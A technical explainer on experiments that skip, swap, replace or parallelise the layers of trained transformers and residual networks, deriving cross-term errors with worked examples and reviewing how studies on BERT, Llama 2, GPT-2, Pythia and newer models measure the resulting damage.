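# Layer swapping, reordering and skipping experiments in transformers

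## How a transformer's layers can be rearranged, and how the damage is measured

Layer rearrangement experiments take a trained transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and run its layers in some arrangement other than the trained one. The experimenters leave the weights as they are. They skip a layer, exchange two, run a stretch of the network backwards or give several layers the same input, and then measure how much worse the predictions get. Most middle layers tolerate this surprisingly well, while the first layer, and often the last, do not. All the evidence comes from open-weight models, because nobody can rearrange a network without access to its insides. (Some researchers also use "layer swapping" for moving layers between two different models, which is a separate subject.)

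### From tokens to predictions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and these vectors then pass through the layers. BERT-base, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The largest version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, has 80 layers.

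A layer here means one whole transformer block, which has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes the two steps, with normalization left out of the notation, as

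x′ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

Together they make x → x + f(x), where f(x) is the layer's update. In some models the inside of f looks different: the Pythia models, as Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, run attention and MLP side by side on the same input. The outer form x + f(x) stays the same. The vector that every layer reads and adds to is the residual stream, and the route by which x travels past f unchanged is a residual or skip connection. (That is a part of the architecture; skipping a layer, below, is something an experimenter does.)

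Normalization rescales vectors to a standard size. Most recent models apply it to the inputs of attention and the MLP, so the residual stream remains a running sum. BERT applies it after each addition, so the result is a rescaled x + f(x). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. For classification tasks, BERT instead uses a small output layer that picks a label.

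A transformer's layers can be rearranged when they all have the same architecture, input width and output width. Each of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 202 million parameters, and only the values of those parameters differ from layer to layer (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024, *Transformer Layers as Painters*). A program can therefore run the layers in any order and still compute an output. That output may be poor, because layer 6 received only layer 5's output during training, and the training objective doesn't require it to work with layer 4's.

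### The interventions

Take a network of five layers that normally runs 1-2-3-4-5.

- Skip: 1-2-4-5. Layer 3 does not run, so x + f(x) shrinks to x and layer 4 receives the output of layer 2. This tests whether the network needs the layer.
- Swap: 1-2-4-3-5. Both layers still run once, in each other's positions. This tests whether their order matters. The two layers need not be neighbours.
- Replacement: 1-2-4-4-5. A copy of layer 4's weights goes into layer 3's position, so layer 4 runs twice and layer 3 not at all. This tests whether one layer can stand in for another.
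- Repeat: 1-2-3-3-4-5. The stack gets longer and loses nothing. This tests what a second application of the same layer does.
- Shuffle and reverse: 1-3-4-2-5 is one possible shuffle of the middle three layers, and 1-4-3-2-5 is their reverse. Both test how much order matters over a whole span.
- Parallel execution: 1-(2,3,4)-5. Layers 2, 3 and 4 all receive the output of layer 1, and layer 5 receives their combined result. This tests whether a layer needs its predecessor's output.

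Skipping layer 3 removes its update, but it also gives layer 4 an input of a kind it never had in training, and either change could cause the damage. Lad and colleagues partly address this by comparing each swap (1-2-4-3-5) with a matching skip (1-2-4-5). The two runs differ only in whether layer 3 runs after layer 4, so the comparison shows whether a layer still helps when it runs in the wrong place. Their skip is a "zero ablation", which sets the layer's update to zero. Other interpretability researchers use mean ablation, which substitutes the layer's average update and so keeps the residual stream closer to its usual state.

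Replacing one layer with a copy of another removes one update and repeats another. The result also depends on which layer is copied. Copying layer 4 over layer 3 gives 1-2-4-4-5, while copying layer 3 over layer 4 gives 1-2-3-3-5, and the damage can differ a good deal between the two. Garcia measures both and keeps the worse figure. Swapping the two layers gives the same order either way, so it needs only one measurement.

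When layers run in parallel, none of them receives the output of the one before it, and the result also depends on how their outputs are combined. If layers 2 to 4 all take x, the output of layer 1, as input, summing their updates gives x + f₂(x) + f₃(x) + f₄(x). Sun and colleagues instead average the layers' outputs, which gives x + (f₂(x) + f₃(x) + f₄(x))/3 and so shrinks the total update to a third of the sum.

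### Measuring the damage

The most direct measure compares the altered model with the original. For each position in a text, both models give a probability to every possible next token. If p is the original distribution and q the altered one, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y)),

summed over all tokens y and then averaged over many positions or prompts. It is zero when the two distributions match, and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. For a sense of scale, suppose only two tokens are possible and the original model gives them 90% and 10%. An altered model that gives 80% and 20% lies about 0.037 nats away. Garcia treats an average below 0.05 as a negligible change and anything from 0.10 up as a sign that two layers compute meaningfully different functions. These cut-offs are conventions.

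Top-1 agreement, a cruder measure, is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It does not always track KL divergence. In the example above, the top token stays the same, so agreement is perfect despite the shift in probabilities. If the original model instead gave two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the altered model gave them 49% and 51%, the top token would change but the KL divergence would be under 0.001. Neither measure uses the correct token, so an altered model that predicted better than the original would still register as damaged.

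Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 12 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 12. A 10% rise in perplexity means about 0.095 nats of extra loss per token, whatever the starting point, so percentage changes are easier to compare between models than raw values. The baseline also depends on the text samples and evaluation settings. Garcia's intact Pythia-1.4B has a perplexity of 13.54 in one evaluation and 15.87 in another.

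Benchmark scores show whether the model can still do tasks, but raw accuracy has a floor, since guessing already earns something. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale each Llama 2 score as

(altered − chance) / (full model − chance),

so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. On a three-way classification task where the full model reaches 80.14%, a score of 56.7% sounds respectable and comes out at 0.5. They then report the median over their benchmarks. That is a robust summary, though a median over five tasks can stay high while one of the five falls to zero, so the curves for single tasks are worth a look too.

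There is also the question of what happens to the weights after the rearrangement. A frozen model keeps its trained weights, and its score reflects what the layers can already do in the new arrangement. If the experimenter fine-tunes the model afterwards, training gets a chance to repair the damage, and a good score shows only that the rearranged network is a good place to start training from. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, report both versions. Their fine-tuning lasts three epochs, fewer than 2,000 weight updates, against more than a million in BERT's original training. (They had also fine-tuned BERT on the task beforehand, which is harmless here, since the layers were then still in their normal order.)

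Sun and colleagues keep Llama 2 frozen except in a side experiment, where they fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version after skipping layers. The standard evaluation for BERT, however, includes fine-tuning, which they do after rearranging the layers. They also ran a version in which they trained only an added output layer, and those are the BERT results to compare with Llama 2's.

### The origin in image networks

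The experiments began with image classifiers, a year before the transformer existed. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied residual networks, whose blocks of convolutions compute y_i = y_{i−1} + f_i(y_{i−1}), the same form as a transformer layer. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and classified small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A second, with 200 layers in 66 blocks, classified images from ImageNet. They trained both in the ordinary way, without stochastic depth, a training method that drops blocks at random and would have prepared the networks for missing blocks. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections in which each layer's output replaces its input. They gave all its layers 128 channels so that any one of them could be removed without a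 size mismatch.

Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its performance to chance, while deleting a single block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image, whose deletion reduced performance modestly. Results on ImageNet were similar. However, the networks also differ in depth, so deleting one of VGG's 15 layers removes a larger share of the network than deleting one of the residual network's 54 blocks. Zhao and colleagues later made a closer comparison, using small convolutional networks that differ only in whether they have skip connections or layer normalization.

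Veit, Wilber and Belongie then deleted many blocks at random. The error rose smoothly with the number deleted, reaching about 20% with ten of the 54 gone, and performance fell severely at twenty. They call the loss up to ten blocks slight, which seems generous because ten deletions roughly triple the full network's 6.10% error. Still, the network classified about 80% of images correctly after losing almost a fifth of its blocks, which is far better than the VGG result.

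In their third experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, gradually increasing the number of swaps. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for the trained order and −1 for its exact reverse. The error again rose smoothly. They describe this as moving high-level operations ahead of low-level ones. But Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber point out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) that the swaps stayed within a stage, a run of blocks that all work at the same size, because the dimensions have to match. So no block from an early stage changed places with one from a late stage. Transformers have no such stages, so experimenters can swap any two layers.

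The explanation on offer in 2016 was that a residual network contains many paths. Two blocks give

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)),

and a signal can enter or bypass each block, which makes 2ⁿ routes through n blocks. A VGG network has one route, and deleting a layer cuts it. Deleting one residual block leaves half the routes intact, and deleting ten leaves 2⁴⁴ of 2⁵⁴, about one in a thousand. (The paper gives a factor of 10⁻⁶, apparently a slip.) The long routes suffer most. The share of routes through x blocks that survives d deletions is C(n−d, x)/C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. For ten deletions out of 54 this works out at 34% of the routes through five blocks, 10% of those through ten, and only about 0.04% of those through 27, the most common length.

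During training, nearly all the gradient came through short paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained only on paths of about that length reached 5.96% error, no worse than the full model. This is why the paper's title describes the network as behaving like an ensemble, meaning a group of shallow networks whose outputs are added together.

The word "path" is slightly imprecise here, because f₂ is non-linear and takes the whole sum y₀ + f₁(y₀) as input, so its output does not split into one piece per path. Greff and colleagues prefer to describe the blocks of a stage as successively refining a single estimate. A smooth rise in error fits both accounts, and both have reappeared in the debate over transformers.

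### Four recurring set-ups

Four studies of transformers come up repeatedly below, but they differ in ways that limit comparison. Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They use 983 validation examples, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and small differences between layers mean little.

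Lad and colleagues test 16 models from five families, though their main plots of damage against depth come from the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The details here follow the June 2025 revision of their paper, which appeared at NeurIPS that year as *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025). Garcia tests the newest and largest models outside the Llama 2 family, but the number of prompts and the set of layer pairs vary between models. For example, Garcia uses 100 prompts of 64 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 500 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen3-8B. Garcia therefore advises comparing interventions within one model and not ranking models against each other.

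| Study | Models (layers) | Main interventions | Data and scores | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | BERT-base (12) | Swap, shuffle, one layer repeated throughout | MNLI subset, 39,271 training and 983 validation examples; accuracy, 80.14% intact, 33% by chance | Frozen, and again after 3 epochs of fine-tuning |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (32), 13B (40), 70B (80); BERT-Large (24) | Skip, swap, replacement, shuffle, reverse, parallel | ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, WinoGrande, LAMBADA, rescaled median; for BERT, plain average of GLUE language tasks | Llama 2 frozen, apart from one side experiment; BERT fine-tuned, with a frozen check |
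| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2 (12–48), Pythia (24–32), Phi (24–32), Llama 3.2 (16–28), Qwen 2.5 (24–36) | Swap of neighbours, skip, repeat | One million tokens of the Pile text collection; KL divergence, top-1 agreement, entropy, benchmarks | Frozen |
| Garcia | From GPT-2 (12–48) to Llama-3.1-8B (32) and Qwen3-8B (36) | Replacement, swap, skip | KL divergence on prompts; WikiText-2 perplexity after skips | Frozen in the main comparisons |

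## What changes when two residual layers are reordered

A residual layer adds its update to x and passes the sum along, so two residual layers produce much the same output in either order. The outputs differ only because each layer's update depends on its input, which includes the other layer's update if that layer ran first. A short calculation shows how this dependence affects the output under each intervention, and why swapping two layers can be nearly harmless while skipping a layer is not.

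### The cross term

Call the two layers' updates f and g, and let f run first. As with two blocks of a residual image network, the output is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

Here x stands for the residual stream at all token positions together, because attention in the second layer can depend on what the first layer wrote at another position.

If g had received x itself, it would have added g(x). The difference, g(x + f(x)) − g(x), is the cross term: the part of g's update that exists only because f ran first. For a small f(x) there is a simple approximation. Let Dg be the matrix of g's derivatives at x, also called its Jacobian, whose entries give the rate at which each number in g's output changes with each number in its input. Then the cross term is roughly Dg times the vector f(x), and the output is

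x + f + g + Dg·f,

with f and g both evaluated at x. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives the same kind of expansion for an attention head and the MLP in the same layer. The bound on the leftover error there grows with the square of the change to the MLP's input, so halving the change cuts the bound to a quarter.

In the opposite order the output is x + g + f + Df·g. Three of the four terms match, and the swap leaves an error of

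Dg·f − Df·g.

In the path picture of Veit and colleagues, swapping f and g replaces the path through f and then g with one through g and then f, which the network never used in training. Mathematicians call the approximate difference between the two orders a Lie bracket. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) uses the same term for the difference that arises when a model takes one gradient step on each of two tasks and the order of the steps varies. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) avoids the approximation by running two modules in both orders on the same input and measuring the length of the difference between the outputs.

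Without skip connections, the two outputs would be g(f(x)) and f(g(x)), which have no term in common. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers of a small, plain convolutional network trained on handwritten digits reduced its accuracy to chance, and adding layer normalization didn't help. With a skip connection around every layer, the same swaps barely lowered accuracy from the 99.1% baseline. But a skip connection guarantees only the shared terms, and whether the cross terms are small depends on what the layers learned.

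### A worked example

Let the residual stream hold just two numbers, x = (1, 1), and let both layers be linear:

f(x) = Ax, with A = [[0, 0.1], [0, 0]]

g(x) = Bx, with B = [[0, 0], [0.1, 0]].

f adds a tenth of the second number to the first, and g adds a tenth of the first number to the second. In the trained order, f turns (1, 1) into (1.1, 1), and g then adds a tenth of 1.1 to the second number, so the intact output is (1.10, 1.11). The cross term contributes 0.01 to the second number. The first-order formulas are exact because the layers are linear.

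| Intervention | Intact output minus altered output | Altered output | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged parallel, looped twice | Dg·f − ¼(Df + Dg)·(f + g) | (1.1025, 1.1025) | 0.008 |
| Summed parallel | Dg·f | (1.10, 1.10) | 0.010 |
| Swap | Dg·f − Df·g | (1.11, 1.10) | 0.014 |
| Averaged parallel, run once | ½(f + g) + Dg·f | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.078 |
| Skip f | f + Dg·f | (1.00, 1.10) | 0.100 |
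| Skip g | g + Dg·f | (1.10, 1.00) | 0.110 |
| Replace f by g | f − g + Dg·f − Dg·g | (1.00, 1.20) | 0.135 |
| Replace g by f | g − f + Dg·f − Df·f | (1.20, 1.00) | 0.149 |

The top three errors contain only cross terms, and the rest contain whole or half updates, which is why the errors jump from about 0.01 to about 0.1.

Running the two layers in parallel and summing their updates loses only the cross term. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) write out the same comparison for real layers, with attention and MLP as separate terms, and hypothesise that the second layer can do without the first layer's contribution to its input. Averaging loses more because it also halves both updates. Looping, which Sun and colleagues test in Llama 2, feeds the average back through the same layers. In this example, two passes restore the missing halves, and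 on the second pass each layer's input also includes half of the other's update, which recovers a quarter of the cross term. Restoring the full sum of n averaged layers takes about n passes.

Replacement does worst here because it loses one update and adds the other twice, and the two updates are perpendicular. This ranking doesn't always hold. If we ignore cross terms, skipping g leaves an error of g, and replacing g with f leaves an error of g − f. When the two updates have equal length, replacement therefore leaves a smaller error than skipping if the angle between them is under 60 degrees.

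The difference between swapping and skipping matters more for interpreting the experiments. Skipping g does about eight times as much harm as swapping the two layers, even though the swap shows that they are nearly independent. Each layer adds something the other doesn't, so both are needed even when the cross terms are so small that the order hardly matters.

### When a swap does as much harm as a skip

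Now take x = (1, 0), f(x) = (0, 0.1·x₁) and g(x) = (x₂, 0), where x₁ and x₂ are the first and second numbers in x. In the original order, f raises the second number from 0 to 0.1, and g then adds it to the first, giving (1.1, 0.1). If g runs first, the second number is still 0, so g adds nothing and f then produces (1, 0.1). Skipping g gives the same output, as does running the two layers in parallel and summing, so the error is 0.100 in all three cases.

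The updates are no larger than in the first example, but g's whole update is now a cross term, because g outputs zero unless f has already run. So small updates alone don't guarantee that layers commute.

Transformers contain pairs like this. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for them in Llama 3.1 70B by removing one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer and measuring how much that later layer's update changed. They did not pass the change on to other layers, so this is close to a direct measurement of pairwise cross terms. On grade-school maths problems, a few pairs stood out, and the two layers in a pair were not always close together. The researchers connect such pairs with mechanisms like induction heads, in which a later attention layer continues a repeated sequence using information that an earlier one stored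 about the preceding token.

Two layers can also commute when their cross terms are large, as long as those terms are equal. If f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x, the output is 6x in either order, but summed parallel execution gives 4x. Passing a swap test therefore doesn't mean that two layers can run in parallel.

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think that equal cross terms may explain why real models tolerate reordering. Across more than 30 language models, it reports that the Jacobians of different layers' updates share their leading singular vectors, which are the input directions to which a layer responds most strongly and the output directions in which it responds. This sharing appears during training and is strongest between neighbouring layers. For linear layers, however, shared directions guarantee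 commuting only if each input direction also produces output along that same direction, as in the scaling layers above.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed each layer's Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B. With the skip connection removed, the overlap between a layer's leading input and output directions stays below about 0.20 in every layer, where 1 would mean that they span the same space. With the skip connection included, the overlap between one layer's leading output directions and the next layer's leading input directions is near the chance level of 0.016. Intuitively, this suggests that the cross terms, meaning the changes that each layer's update causes in the other's, are small rather than large and equal, but the evidence is indirect. A Jacobian's output directions describe how an update changes when its input changes, and they needn't match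 the direction of the update f(x) itself. These Jacobians also cover one token position at a time, so they miss anything that one layer writes at one position and a later layer reads from another.

### Normalization and the size of real updates

The worked examples ignore normalization, which affects how strongly g responds to f. Many recent models use root-mean-square normalization, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries and multiplies the result by learned scales. Khemais bounds the derivative of this normalization, and the bound shrinks as the residual stream grows. Roughly, adding the same f(x) changes the normalized vector less when x is large, so g's response depends on the size of f(x) relative to x.

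Csordás and colleagues measured that ratio in Llama 3.1 70B. It stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. They also skipped each layer in turn, this time letting the effects pass from layer to layer, and recorded the largest relative change in later layers' updates. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but affected the model's predictions about as much. They describe the computations in these late layers as "important, but independent", the same combination as in the first worked example. The main measurements use only ten maths problems, so the exact profile may differ on other text.

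Real layers differ greatly from the worked example. Fernando and Guitchounts divide the size of the update's Jacobian by the size of the whole layer's Jacobian, including the skip connection. In Llama 3.1 8B this ratio falls from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth, compared with 0.07 in the worked example. First-order formulas are still useful for seeing which terms an intervention removes, but I wouldn't trust them to predict how much damage the intervention does.

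The architecture doesn't guarantee small cross terms either. Khemais notes that there is no general limit on how steeply attention can respond to a change in its input, so any bound has to be local to the actual activations. Khemais derives such a bound and finds no violations at twelve sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but doesn't chain it through the layers between two distant ones. BERT needs a further correction because it normalizes the residual sum itself. The size of an error in the residual stream also doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost, because later layers may amplify or shrink the error and the unembedding may barely respond to its direction.

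### Why a swap should disturb less than a replacement

Garcia uses the same expansion to explain why swapping two neighbours usually does less damage than copying one over the other. In the notation above, the swap error is Df·g − Dg·f and the replacement error is approximately f − g, ignoring smaller cross terms. If the Jacobians shrink every vector they multiply (that is, if they are contractive), then Df·g is smaller than g and Dg·f is smaller than f, while the replacement error contains both updates at full size.

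This compares typical sizes and doesn't prove that a swap always causes less error than a replacement, because f and g can nearly cancel in the replacement error. Take f(x) = (0, 0.1·x₁) and g(x) = (0, 0.1·x₂) at x = (1, 1). Both Jacobians are strongly contractive, and both updates equal (0, 0.1). Running g twice gives the intact output, (1, 1.21), while the swap is off by 0.01. Copying f over g is also off by 0.01, so under Garcia's rule of keeping the worse replacement, the swap and replacement errors would be equal. Two functions can agree at a point and still have different derivatives there, although Garcia argues that similar layers should also have similar Jacobians, in which case both errors vanish.

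The contractivity assumption mostly fails. Garcia estimated the spectral norm of each layer's Jacobian, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, on ten prompts. In GPT-2-Medium, counting layers from 0, the average was about 18 at layer 0, between 1.06 and 1.47 in layers 4 to 11, and 0.75 at layer 20, the only layer whose norm stayed below 1 on every prompt. In Pythia-410M, no layer averaged below 1, and the last one averaged 12.3. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the spectral norm describes the direction of greatest stretch, while the cross term depends only on the direction of the other layer's update. Garcia also suggests that the two cross terms may cancel in layers that are otherwise quite different, but whether they do can't be determined from the norms alone.

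Garcia adds that later layers with large Jacobians amplify the replacement error. These layers also act on the swap error, so amplification can explain a difference in the ratio of the two errors only if they point in different directions.

The argument also weakens with distance. Swapping neighbours reverses the order of one pair of layers, but swapping layers d positions apart reverses 2d − 1 pairs, because each of the two also changes places with every layer in between. Every reversed pair adds its own cross terms, while the main part of the replacement error remains f − g at any distance. Swaps should therefore lose their advantage as the layers get further apart, and they do in the 152-million-parameter models that Garcia trained from scratch. In the version with rotary position encodings, which mark token positions inside attention, the median ratio of swap damage to replacement damage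 was 0.35 for neighbours, 0.80 at distance two, 1.16 at three and 1.44 at four. In the version with learned position vectors, it rose from 0.56 to 1.36. The ratios above 1 are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that swaps never did more damage than replacements in any tested combination, and they limit the Jacobian argument to layers that are close together.

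## Swapping two layers

Two functions commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. Probably no two layers of a real transformer commute exactly, so experimenters measure how close they come. Garcia treats the average KL divergence after a swap as the distance between the two layers, and measures replacement distance the same way.

A pair commutes for practical purposes when its swap distance is small, but that distance depends on both the layers and the text. For example, swapping two layers that jointly continue repeated sequences could have almost no effect on most text but a large effect wherever a sequence repeats, and an average would mostly hide this. Garcia's replacement tests on GPT-2-Medium illustrate how much results can vary between prompts, with the mildest pair averaging 0.036 nats over 100 prompts but reaching 0.25 on the worst one.

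### All 66 pairs in BERT

Zhao and colleagues swapped each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers in their fine-tuned BERT-base and tested the model without further training. Accuracy fell by 2% on average from the baseline of 80.14%. On 983 validation examples, this is a net loss of only 16 to 20 correct answers, depending on whether the 2% is relative or in percentage points. A swap that makes 60 correct answers wrong and 40 wrong answers correct has the same net loss as one that only makes 20 correct answers wrong.

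Still, the average limits how much damage swapping layers 1 and 2 could have done. If that swap had reduced BERT to guessing, it would have lost 47 points, enough by itself to raise the average loss above 4 points. With an average loss of 2 points, no single swap can have lost more than about 22 points, unless other swaps improved the model. So BERT's first layer can be swapped with its neighbour without ruining the model, unlike the first layers of the GPT-2 and Pythia models below.

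Zhao and colleagues then swapped all 66 possible pairs of layers and averaged the accuracy at each distance between the swapped layers. Accuracy generally fell as the distance grew, which they take as a sign that neighbouring layers are more similar. However, swapping layers that are further apart also reverses the order of more pairs of layers, so accuracy should fall with distance even if all layers were equally similar.

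The trend reverses above distance nine. Only three of the 66 swaps are that long: 1 with 11, 2 with 12, and 1 with 12. Swapping layer 1 with layer 11 gives 62% accuracy, and swapping it with layer 12 gives 70%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model, these are about 0.61 and 0.78. The second result is striking because swapping the first and last layers reverses 21 of the network's 66 pairwise layer orderings. The gap between 62% and 70% is too large to be explained by the small validation set, but a different fine-tuning run might not reproduce it.

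Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first and last layers are "remarkably similar", perhaps because both are close to the model's input or output. They cite a separate measurement, in which they trained a linear map to imitate each attention and MLP component and scored how well it did. The MLPs were closer to linear at both ends of the network than in the middle. But the first layer's attention component doesn't fit this pattern, and two nearly linear functions can be completely different from each other.

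A swap is also the wrong test for similarity. Copying layer 1 over layer 12 and, separately, layer 12 over layer 1 would test it more directly. Skipping both layers would help too, because if that also left accuracy near 70%, the swap would show only that the fine-tuned classifier barely needs either of them. The paper includes neither control.

Three more epochs of fine-tuning recover most of the accuracy lost in the pair swaps. Zhao and colleagues infer from this and their other experiments that BERT extracts simple features first, regardless of which layers run first. That may be right, but final accuracy is weak evidence for it. Testing it properly would require looking for the features in each layer of the rearranged network.

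### Neighbour swaps and matching skips

Lad and colleagues ran a matching skip for every swap, a control that the BERT experiment lacks. Each average covers a million tokens, so sampling noise is not a concern, but they caution that this averaging may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

The damage from swapping or skipping a layer varies with depth in broadly the same way in every model. Altering the first layer in either way is catastrophic, whatever the model's size. The model's predictions then have very high entropy, meaning that it spreads probability thinly over many tokens rather than repeatedly favouring one. (For GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, a perfectly even spread would have an entropy of 10.8 nats.) Both interventions do far less damage in the middle of the network. At the end, the effects differ between model families. Scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA follow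 a similar pattern across all 16 models. The paper plots these results as curves and does not give values for individual layers.

Lad and colleagues say in their abstract that models retain 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy after the interventions, and this is the figure people usually quote. They never specify in the body of the paper which layers the range covers, or whether it spans models, layers or both. It almost certainly excludes the first layer, where interventions make the models fail badly. It is safest to read the range as a rough description of interventions away from the sensitive layers at either end, not as a guarantee for any given layer. The term "accuracy" is also ambiguous, because the results in the body are for top-1 agreement with the original model, which is different from the share of the original's correct answers that are kept.

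Even at the top of the range, the change is visible in generated text. If the altered model matches the original on 95% of tokens, mismatches are independent, and both models always output their most likely token, the chance that they generate the same 100 tokens is about 0.6%.

Lad and colleagues find that swapping a middle layer with the next one does less harm than skipping it. The swap restores the layer's update one step late, which helps only if the late update resembles the one that skipping removes. The 60-degree rule for replacement applies here too, if we ignore the effect on the other layer. So the middle layers evidently still do something useful when they run out of order.

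This is weaker than saying the layers commute, because a swap could do half as much damage as a skip and still do a lot. Lad and colleagues read the result only as a sign that some operations in the network commute, and they call for more experiments.

### What a layer does in its new position

They also swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL and recorded what each layer's attention and MLP wrote to the residual stream. They compared the direction of each output with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In general, a component's output keeps much of its direction after the swap, so the cross terms from the previous section don't turn the update very far. They may still change its length, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

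More surprisingly, the output of MLPs in the earlier middle layers apparently depends a good deal on what the residual stream already contains. When layer 4 runs before layer 3, for example, its MLP's output resembles layer 3's usual MLP output more than its own. Lad and colleagues see this as evidence for iterative inference, the same refinement of a single estimate that Greff and colleagues saw in residual image networks.

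Refinement would make swaps have little effect even though the layers are not independent, because large cross terms cancel in a swap if they are equal. Suppose that one layer moves the residual stream half of the remaining distance towards some target, and another moves it a third of the remaining distance. A third of the original distance is left in either order. In a real pair, both layers would need to adjust in this way. The reported similarity covers only the layer that moves earlier, so it supports only one of the two adjustments.

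The pattern changes around the middle of the network. In the second half, an MLP's output keeps its direction after a swap and is close to perpendicular to its neighbours' outputs. These MLPs seem to add their own contribution whether or not the neighbour has run, as in the first worked example. Csordás and colleagues used a different method and found similar independence in the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B. If both readings are correct, swaps do little damage in either half of the network, but for different reasons.

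In the second half of GPT-2 XL, neighbouring layers' attention outputs become more alike and change little when the layers move, whereas in the second half of Pythia-1.4B they become closer to perpendicular and more sensitive to position. With only two models, it is hard to know whether this is a difference between model families or between these two particular networks.

### Why GPT-2 survives a swap at the end

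Swapping the last two layers of GPT-2 models largely preserves their predictions. In some other models, the same swap is about as destructive as a swap at the start and also produces very high entropy. Among the eight models in the main plots, these must be Pythia models.

Llama 2 seems closer to Pythia here. Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts the final word of a passage. They plotted one curve for skipping layer N and another for switching layer N with layer N+1, the same pairing that Lad and colleagues use. The middle layers tolerate both changes fairly well, but the first and last few do not, and skipping the early ones is catastrophic. As with the GPT-2 and Pythia profiles, the paper describes the curves without giving values for each layer, so it is unclear how badly a switch at the very end hurts Llama 2.

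Garcia's results for GPT-2-Medium contradict each other on the last two layers, so they aren't a reliable independent check on GPT-2. Garcia reports a replacement distance below 0.10 nats for every neighbouring pair except the first, and also reports that swaps never did more damage than replacements. Swapping the last two layers should therefore produce a distance below 0.10 nats. But Garcia also says that every pair involving the last layer exceeds 2.0 nats.

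Lad and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the greater redundancy of GPT-2 models, without settling on one.

The first is depth. GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B have similar numbers of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of about 31 million each, while Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of about 50 million. More and smaller layers could mean more gradual changes, so swapping two of them would do less harm. But this may not explain the result for the last layer, because GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M both have 24 layers of about 12.6 million parameters each, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers. If these models behave like the rest of their families, neither the number of layers nor their size can be what protects GPT-2. Comparing the last-layer swap in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M would quickly test this.

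Another suggested factor is the arrangement of attention and MLP, which run one after the other in GPT-2 and side by side in Pythia. But Llama 2 also runs them one after the other, and its last few layers are still among the sensitive ones, so a sequential arrangement is probably not enough on its own to make the last layers less sensitive to swaps.

Dropout, which was used to train GPT-2, is harder to assess. It sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them, which could plausibly encourage redundancy. However, it removes individual activations, not whole layers, so it isn't obvious why it would make the order of the last two layers matter less. A clean test would be to train two small models that differ only in dropout, with several random seeds each, and swap their last two layers. Varying the depth at a fixed total size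 in the same way would test the first explanation.

Another candidate is weight tying. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both its embedding and its unembedding, while Pythia and Llama 2 use two separate ones. Lad and colleagues bring up this difference to explain an unusual burst of attention in GPT-2's final layers, but it could also affect the swap, since the unembedding is applied to the vectors that the last layers produce. One could do a first check without any training by swapping the last two layers in each of two Qwen 2.5 models, the 3-billion-parameter model, which ties the two matrices, and the 7-billion-parameter model, which doesn't. These models also differ in size and depth, so a difference between their results would only justify a proper experiment with matched models.

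### Newer models, and the effect of training

Garcia extends the swap test to models with 8 billion parameters. For every pair of neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B, replacing one with the other changed the predictions only slightly, and swapping the two changed them even less. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests gave much more divergent results, including different rankings of which layers are safe to remove. So anyone who calls middle layers "interchangeable" needs to specify the test, even for two models of the same size and broadly the same design.

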